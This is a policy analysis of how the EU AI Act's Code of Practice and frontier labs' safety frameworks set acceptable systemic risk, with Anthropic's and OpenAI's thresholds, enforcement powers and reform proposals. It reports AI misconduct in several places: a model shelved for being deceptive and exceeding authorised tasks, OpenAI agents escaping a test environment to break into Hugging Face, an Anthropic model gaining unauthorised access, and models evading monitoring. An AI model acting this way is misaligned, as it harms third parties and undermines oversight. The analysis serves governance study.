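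OpenAI's public summary has a heading for harmful manipulation but no tiers. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable, since an influence campaign depends on accounts and audiences that laboratory tests don't include. But manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires tiers, so OpenAI falls short of the Code unless its full Framework includes them.

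OpenAI's top tier for loss of control covers models so good at concealment that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that they are evading human control. A tester could not rely on monitoring to establish that a model was still below this tier, so the company would have to act at the middle tier, where a model can already evade many kinds of test. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory too.

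### What happens when a competitor is less careful

OpenAI said in its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had objected to the clause.

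The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such clause, but OpenAI has not replaced the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published at the end of July, describes the Preparedness Framework as "updated in 2025", which suggests that its clause was still in force.

Anthropic has changed its position more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the idea that Anthropic would keep its own risk acceptable whatever other developers did. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models.

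The current policy has commitments for three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead:** if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **All close competitors have strong safeguards:** it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard:** it will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is comparable, but will not necessarily delay.

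None of these covers a close race in which a rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation that worries Anthropic. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to doing so. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, it must explain the comparison in its published Risk Report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

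The last of the three commitments resembles British good practice, because it requires a company to try to adopt a precaution that another company has shown to be affordable. But in Britain, trying to reach good practice does not entitle a company to operate below it.

Anthropic's argument, like other arguments from marginal risk, has some truth in it, but every company can make it. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Under the Code, a signatory that finds its systemic risks unacceptable may not proceed, even if its competitors do, although it has considerable freedom to define "unacceptable".

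### How twelve companies' frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, which gave 780 scores, and published their reasons and supporting quotations. One researcher initially scored how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and another scored governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

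Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows six of the companies that have signed at least the Code's safety chapter.

| Company | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Reducing risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
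| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

No company reached 25% in the column on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes the criteria on risk tolerance. One of these criteria asks only for a tolerance in words, such as a scenario that the company would not accept, so the low scores were not due to the researchers insisting on a probability throughout. No company published scores for the probability and severity of the risks it had modelled.

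Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk areas the researchers suggested, but it lost marks for discretionary wording. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Mistral AI promised to publish a framework, but it had not done so when the researchers made their assessment.

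The scores measure companies' written commitments. A company could score well for defining a threshold but set it far too high, or it could break its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. The scores also depend on judgement and may be biased. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% where the researchers gave it 21%, because it considered more than written commitments.

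A company that combined the best existing promise on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have raised their low scores a great deal by copying each other's promises, without any new science.

The assessment predates OpenAI's new framework and Anthropic's rewritten one, so it is already out of date for the two leaders. OpenAI now states a severity of harm, but Stelling and colleagues want a risk tolerance to include a probability too. METR has since examined whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions about risk, which the earlier method could not do.

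### How Anthropic justifies its risks

The Code requires providers to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary. OpenAI also publishes details of its assessments in the system cards that accompany its major releases. In its public framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are. The only example it gives is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

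Anthropic publishes a longer justification in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover several models. These reports must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, which the Code's acceptance test does not require. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to argue its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This structure resembles a safety case because critics can challenge one claim at a time.

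The claims are in words rather than numbers, however. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe misalignment that is present throughout their behaviour and has gone unnoticed. If they did have one, it considers it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance of a misalignment that the precautions would not contain. Another might take them to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves 2%. Under a limit of 0.5%, the risk would be acceptable on the first reading but not on the second. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which would lower both figures, but the tenfold difference between the readings would remain.

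*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the document, notes that the company had raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. In the Alder example, ten days without working safeguards used up the whole safety margin. How much Anthropic's gap mattered depends on how wide it was and whether anybody exploited it, but a margin that assumes quick repairs gives little protection if the company does not notice the fault.

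### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's most numerical threshold is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which its policy includes because all the other dangers could then develop very quickly. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

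Twice the rate means that one year brings as much progress as used to take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so training becomes nine times as effective. At twice the rate, it would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

The threshold has been hard to apply even though it includes a number. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic concluded in that month's Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

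Anthropic then clarified the threshold twice. In April it specified that the rate of progress had to double, not just its researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Both clarifications are defensible, since the company wanted to identify the start of runaway acceleration. But they also ruled out readings that would have made the threshold easier to reach, at a time when its models were getting closer to it.

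Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, which had access to internal data, published its own assessment on 5 November. Its main finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

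Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, in the system card for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

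In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR's range extends well above and below two, so it does not show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's example, progress at 1.3 times the old rate would make training about 17 times as effective each year, and progress at three times the old rate would make it 729 times as effective. The baselines also differ, since Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly to research.

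A safety margin is meant for this kind of uncertainty. If Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the threshold as reached at 1.5 times the old rate, METR's central estimate would have been clearly above that level. The word "expect" in the policy partly serves the same purpose, because it allows the company to act before the evidence is complete. Anthropic did so in this case, but only after an outside organisation had published its estimate.

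Outsiders could not check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The AI Office would be better able to check the evidence in a Model Report, because the Code allows a provider to redact only what national security law requires.

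Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to delay only in the first two of the competitive situations described above. Its plans at this level include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic alignment tests, and outside review of its Risk Reports.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's measures as voluntary steps towards principles he would like to see in legislation. Nobody could therefore have predicted Anthropic's most restrictive decision of the year by reading its thresholds.

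### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

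This is good evidence that a provider will give up a planned release for safety reasons, at least for a few weeks, but weaker evidence that the published criteria work. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do, such as evade detection, whereas the reported failures concern what this model tended to do. A model well below the top tier can still deceive its users too often. The public framework does not state how much deception is too much, so an outsider could not have used it to predict that GPT-6.1 Astra would fail or to work out how much better its successor had to be.

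The Code allows providers to add criteria based on a model's tendencies. OpenAI could do so by publishing the standard it applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, for example as the highest acceptable rate of unauthorised actions in a given set of tests.

### Why the companies prefer words to numbers

Anthropic argues that AI is changing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be sufficient. A fixed test may miss a new danger or trigger expensive precautions too early. The company has also found lists of required controls too rigid.

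Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in computing power between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict with confidence what a larger model would do. It replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates. OpenAI gives a more specific reason for caution about nuclear weapons, saying that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting.

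Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is young, but they object that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it complied. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the August Risk Report. He thinks Anthropic concedes several objections in it but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

Anthropic has also shown that it can set a measurable goal. In February 2026 it committed to building an internal system that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it compared the system with the participants on its biological weapons filters between April and September and met the goal in October, nearly three months early.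 Anthropic assessed its own results, and outperforming bounty hunters does not prove that the filters would stop a state. But the goal is easy to understand, and setting it did not require a stable science of risk.

The companies' reasons are a better argument for leaving the tests open than for leaving out the limit. OpenAI could commit to a fixed maximum for the chance that a model will contribute to 50 deaths, and keep improving its estimate of that chance. Nuclear operators do much the same when they recalculate a plant's risk by better methods and compare it with a figure that ONR published years earlier. An early estimate for AI might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but with a fixed limit the company would have to defend that estimate instead of the word "acceptable".

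Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

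## Who decides how much systemic risk is acceptable?

Under the Code, the provider decides how much systemic risk is acceptable. It does not need the AI Office's approval, but the Office can challenge its decision and has had legal powers to back up a challenge since August 2026. Competitors, outside testers, standards bodies and courts can also influence the decision.

### How competitors shape the standard

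The standard for judging a provider's methods comes partly from its competitors. The Code defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter say, in a statement that Zacherl reproduces, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

Suppose Alder, the invented provider, and nine competitors each spend a week trying to break their own filters before a release. A month of testing would reveal more weaknesses but delay every launch. If the AI Office objects that a week is too short, Alder can answer that the whole industry accepts a week.

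The standard is not completely circular. A method qualifies only if providers accept it as the best, so a common shortcut they all know to be inferior would not. Testing must also meet the state of the art, which includes academic research.

The definition also covers only methods, so ten providers could agree on an excellent way to estimate the chance of a cyberattack, set limits anywhere from 0.1% to 5% a year, and all still follow best practice. An official judging Alder's limit of 0.5% would have little to compare it with except the other nine providers' limits. If several of them raised their limits, Alder's would start to look strict.

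### Who decides inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The Code presumes that a provider has done this properly if it adopts the following structure, in a form that suits its risks:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates, and lead the response to serious incidents.
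- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, carries out risk assessments and monitors how the company manages the risks. This person must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance:** an internal auditor or someone similar checks whether the whole process is adequate and reports to the board.

Ownership goes to the head of research, even though they want the model released, because they control the people who can make it safer. A separate safety department might only be able to complain. The chief risk officer is there to provide a more independent view.

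Suppose Alder's head of research thinks the remaining cyber risk is 0.4% a year and the chief risk officer thinks it is 0.8%. Alder's limit is 0.5%, so the release depends on whose estimate the company uses. Measure 8.1 does not give the chief risk officer a veto or specify who settles the disagreement. The board committee could settle it, but only if Alder's own rules refer the dispute to the committee. Alder would have to describe in its Model Report how it reached the decision, so the AI Office could ask about the higher estimate.

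The other two Measures under Commitment 8 concern resources and culture. The people responsible for risk must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests compete with training for the same chips. Signs of a healthy risk culture include pay and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

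In October 2026 the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these provisions. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and examines the text's wording, context and purpose. It also relates the Measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. Reports like this could make best practice less circular, because they bring in standards that AI companies did not write. But Commitment 8 is about who manages the risk, not how much risk is acceptable, so a company could assign every responsibility perfectly and still set its limit at 5%.

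### Outside evaluators, standards and courts

The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test a model before release, with two exceptions. The first covers models that qualify for the easier route for similar models. The second covers providers that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. These providers must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

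Evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, but the provider selects them and makes the final decision. If they found that Alder's model could solve ten-hour hacking challenges, Alder could still release it, but would have to explain in its Model Report whether and how the finding affected its decision.

Outside the Code, companies also have a lot of discretion over whether to give external evaluators access to their models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that access then depends on the company's good faith rather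 than on a regulator.

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model's systemic risk. The alert can lead to an official evaluation, and the AI Office can appoint members of the panel to carry it out. The panel cannot order a provider to do anything.

Standards bodies could become more powerful than either group of experts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only a harmonised standard, not the Code, creates a legal presumption of compliance. If a future standard contained a numerical limit, a standards committee, rather than each provider, would in effect decide how much risk is acceptable. If the standard instead required providers to set their own criteria, they would keep that decision, and the AI Office would find it harder to object.

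Courts will ultimately decide what the Act means. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, who thinks many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act, so a fined provider could argue there that its criteria were adequate. The judgment might become as important for AI as *Edwards* is for British safety law.

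National courts can also hear claims for compensation. The EU has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One difficulty is dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model. In a negligence case, a judge would ask whether the provider had taken reasonable care, regardless of the risk limit it had set itself. This gives victims a say that they lack under the Code, but only after the harm. Compensation claims also work badly for the largest disasters. At £2 million a death, an outbreak that killed 100,000 people would cost £200 billion, far more than most companies could pay.

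### What the AI Office can do

The Commission formally holds the enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August 2026, and acts mainly through the AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as a series of steps, from requests for information to evaluations and then corrective measures, backed by fines.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
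|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The AI Office needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93(1)(a) | Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | Necessary and appropriate |
| 93(1)(b) | Request measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level |
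| 93(1)(c) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Necessary and appropriate |
| 93(3) | Make a provider's promises legally binding | The provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a formal dialogue |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the Act, intentionally or through negligence |

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If Alder had a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

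The Commission can evaluate a model before it goes on the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the Code gives the AI Office little time to do so, since the Office may receive the Framework only about a week before release and the Model Report only on release day.

Fines may also take a long time. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. A leading AI company may replace its best model two or three times in a year.

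### Can the AI Office reject a provider's criteria?

The AI Act does not mention acceptance criteria, so it has no procedure for approving or rejecting them. The AI Office would have to base any objection to such criteria on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

Suppose Alder set its cyber limit at 5% a year. The Code requires Alder to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. If the AI Office found the justification inadequate, it could conclude that Alder was not following the Code and so could not rely on the Code to show compliance. Alder would then have to prove by other means that it met Article 55. If it failed, the Commission could find an infringement and fine Alder. The Commission could do this even if Alder had followed every Measure, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

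The AI Office would find it harder to order Alder to adopt a stricter limit. *Article 93*, in the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign companies, but does not mention Article 55 there. The Commission can request measures to mitigate systemic risks only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious concern.

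This works well if the model itself is dangerous. If Alder released its model without safeguards, at a risk of 2% to 4% a year, an evaluation would probably reveal the danger, and the Commission could require safeguards. But suppose Alder kept its 5% limit and voluntarily added safeguards that brought the risk down to 0.4%. An evaluation would show that the model was fairly safe, so the Commission would have no basis for requesting mitigation. The bad limit would stay in the Framework, and Alder could apply it to its next model.

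The Commission can request a recall without a prior evaluation, but recalling a safe model because of a badly chosen limit would hardly be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office would probably start a dialogue with Alder, publish guidance or threaten to find an infringement of Article 55 instead. It can therefore treat a provider's criteria as inadequate, but it has no explicit power to replace them with its own.

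### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", is misleading.

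Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the powers, but did not name the companies. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the AI Office questioned about 30 companies on model safety, transparency and copyright. Only 21 companies had signed the Code by September, so the AI Office must have questioned some non-signatories. This was a good start, because routine questions to the whole industry give officials a basis for comparison before anything goes wrong.

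The AI Office also opened channels for public complaints, for reports from companies that build on others' models, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel follows a recommendation by the Code's chairs. A whistleblower could be especially useful to the AI Office where a company's risk staff disagreed with the decision to release a model and the company played down the dispute in its Model Report.

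In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

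These subjects are closely related to the acceptance decision, since a provider's justification for accepting a risk depends on its tests and safeguards. But all the enforcement steps made public by early December were requests for information, so nobody yet knows how the AI Office will respond to criteria it considers too weak.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of the system because OpenAI had a detailed framework. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they escaped from the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model.

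The Code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on the day Hugging Face announced the breach, its five days ended on the day OpenAI disclosed that role publicly.

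Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable and write that OpenAI informed the AI Office as well as the public. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be true if the AI Office did not share OpenAI's notification, or received it after the post appeared.

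Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident could exclude them because it requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's list of deadlines includes cyberattacks, but the Act's definition takes precedence. If an agent broke into a company's servers and left without copying anything, the incident might not meet that definition.

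In the Code, a "near miss" is an event that could have become a serious incident. A provider must consider near misses when it decides whether to update a Model Report, but does not have to report each one. British law is stricter about warning signs. For example, an offshore operator must report a significant gas leak even if nothing ignites and nobody is hurt.

According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that an internal evaluation is exempt testing. But Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and these agents did not stay inside the test. A planned experiment on the internet would lose the exemption, so it would be strange if a provider kept it because the experiment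 was accidental.

The incident also raises doubts about any earlier finding that the models' risks were acceptable. If it undermined the original justification, OpenAI would have to update its Model Report, and the extent of the changes would depend on what the company had argued. The incident would seriously weaken a justification for GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on the model staying within its assigned task. A justification that relied on filters to stop criminal customers might still hold if OpenAI had switched those filters off for the test.

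There may have been no Model Report to update for the unreleased model. The acceptance test also applies before release, but the AI Office would normally see the reasoning only when the model went on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face happened before then.

### Why UK regulators have more control

In Britain, HSE published its limits on the recommendation of a public inquiry and revised them after public comment. Regulators there can also refuse to let a nuclear or offshore installation start. The EU has held no comparable inquiry into how much risk from AI people will tolerate. Companies, researchers and civil society commented on drafts of the Code, but the final text lets providers set the limit.

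A defender of the Code could argue that this difference is exaggerated. British companies also write their own safety cases, estimate their own risks and know their plants better than any inspector. HSE says that its limits on the risk to individuals are rarely the binding constraint. On this view, companies in both systems largely decide what is safe enough, and the regulator checks their reasoning.

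This is a fair description of who does the analysis, but a nuclear operator cannot choose the figure that ONR compares its result with. If the operator calculates a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, the risk is five times ONR's limit, and the operator can't fix this by adopting its own limit of 1 in 10,000.

The operator's greater knowledge is a good reason to let it estimate the risk, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much risk other people should bear. Alder's engineers know more than anyone in Brussels about how their model might help a hacker, but they have no special insight into whether Europeans should accept a 0.5% annual chance of a billion-euro attack.

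Even if someone other than the provider sets the limit, the regulator must be able to tell when a risk estimate is wrong, and the AI Office is short of staff. The Code's chairs endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for general-purpose AI by 2030. Without enough experts, officials might hold every provider to the same limit and still accept a faulty calculation showing that a model meets it.

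### Proposals for reform

The most direct reform would be for a public body to set the limits. It could begin with the largest disasters, for example by capping the yearly chance that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths. Providers would still estimate that chance for their own models, but they could no longer choose the limit to suit the estimate. Anthropic has said that third parties should probably judge developers' safety arguments, so this idea has some support within the industry.

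Martino Lena thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. Like the companies' own reasons for avoiding numbers, this is a better argument against fixing a particular test than against setting a limit on deaths. The wide variation in probability estimates is a harder problem, because a provider could meet almost any limit by choosing a favourable estimate. A public limit would also need rules for dealing with uncertainty.

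Comparable reporting would help with this. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and formats when they evaluate biological risk. If one provider compares its model with an internet search and another uses last year's best model as its baseline, the AI Office cannot tell which model is more dangerous. The paper also finds that providers pay less consistent attention to special arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, that can change a model's biological risk. Officials have little insight into how companies respond to worrying results. The paper makes nine recommendations for more complete and comparable assessments.

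Common reporting would produce much of the evidence needed to set a limit, without requiring anyone to agree on one first. The main danger is that a shared format could lead every provider to run the same tests and overlook the same risks. The AI Office could reduce this danger by requiring a common core of tests and allowing providers to add others.

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside a company. EU staff on site could see test results before the Model Report arrives and notice when a company's risk officer disagrees with its head of research. Placing three people at each of 15 providers would take 45 staff, nearly half of the 100 that the chairs wanted for the whole safety unit. Inspectors who work alongside a company's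 staff for years may come to share their views. Unless the AI Office could stop a release, its inspectors might only be able to watch as a company made a decision they thought was wrong.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which a provider has to make a value judgement. The provider would have to explain its choice at each point, but the AI Office would not dictate the answer. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in testing, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This may overstate the model's abilities, but the opposite assumption could hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI's choice is sensible, but it is a value judgement, because more data about refusals would not show which mistake is worse.

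The same model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released it anyway, relied on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. This is in effect an acceptance criterion, and a public list would make it easier to find and compare with other companies' choices. But disclosure only helps if somebody can act on it, because a provider could openly explain a reckless choice and carry on.

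Finally, there is a case for leaving the criteria with providers for now. While the science is immature, a regulator could easily set the wrong threshold, and if providers try different approaches, everyone can learn which work best. But this argument depends on the approaches being visible and comparable, which they mostly are not. It also justifies providers' discretion only until the science improves, and no date or condition currently ends that discretion. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so by July 2027 it will have to consider whether providers should still set their own limits.
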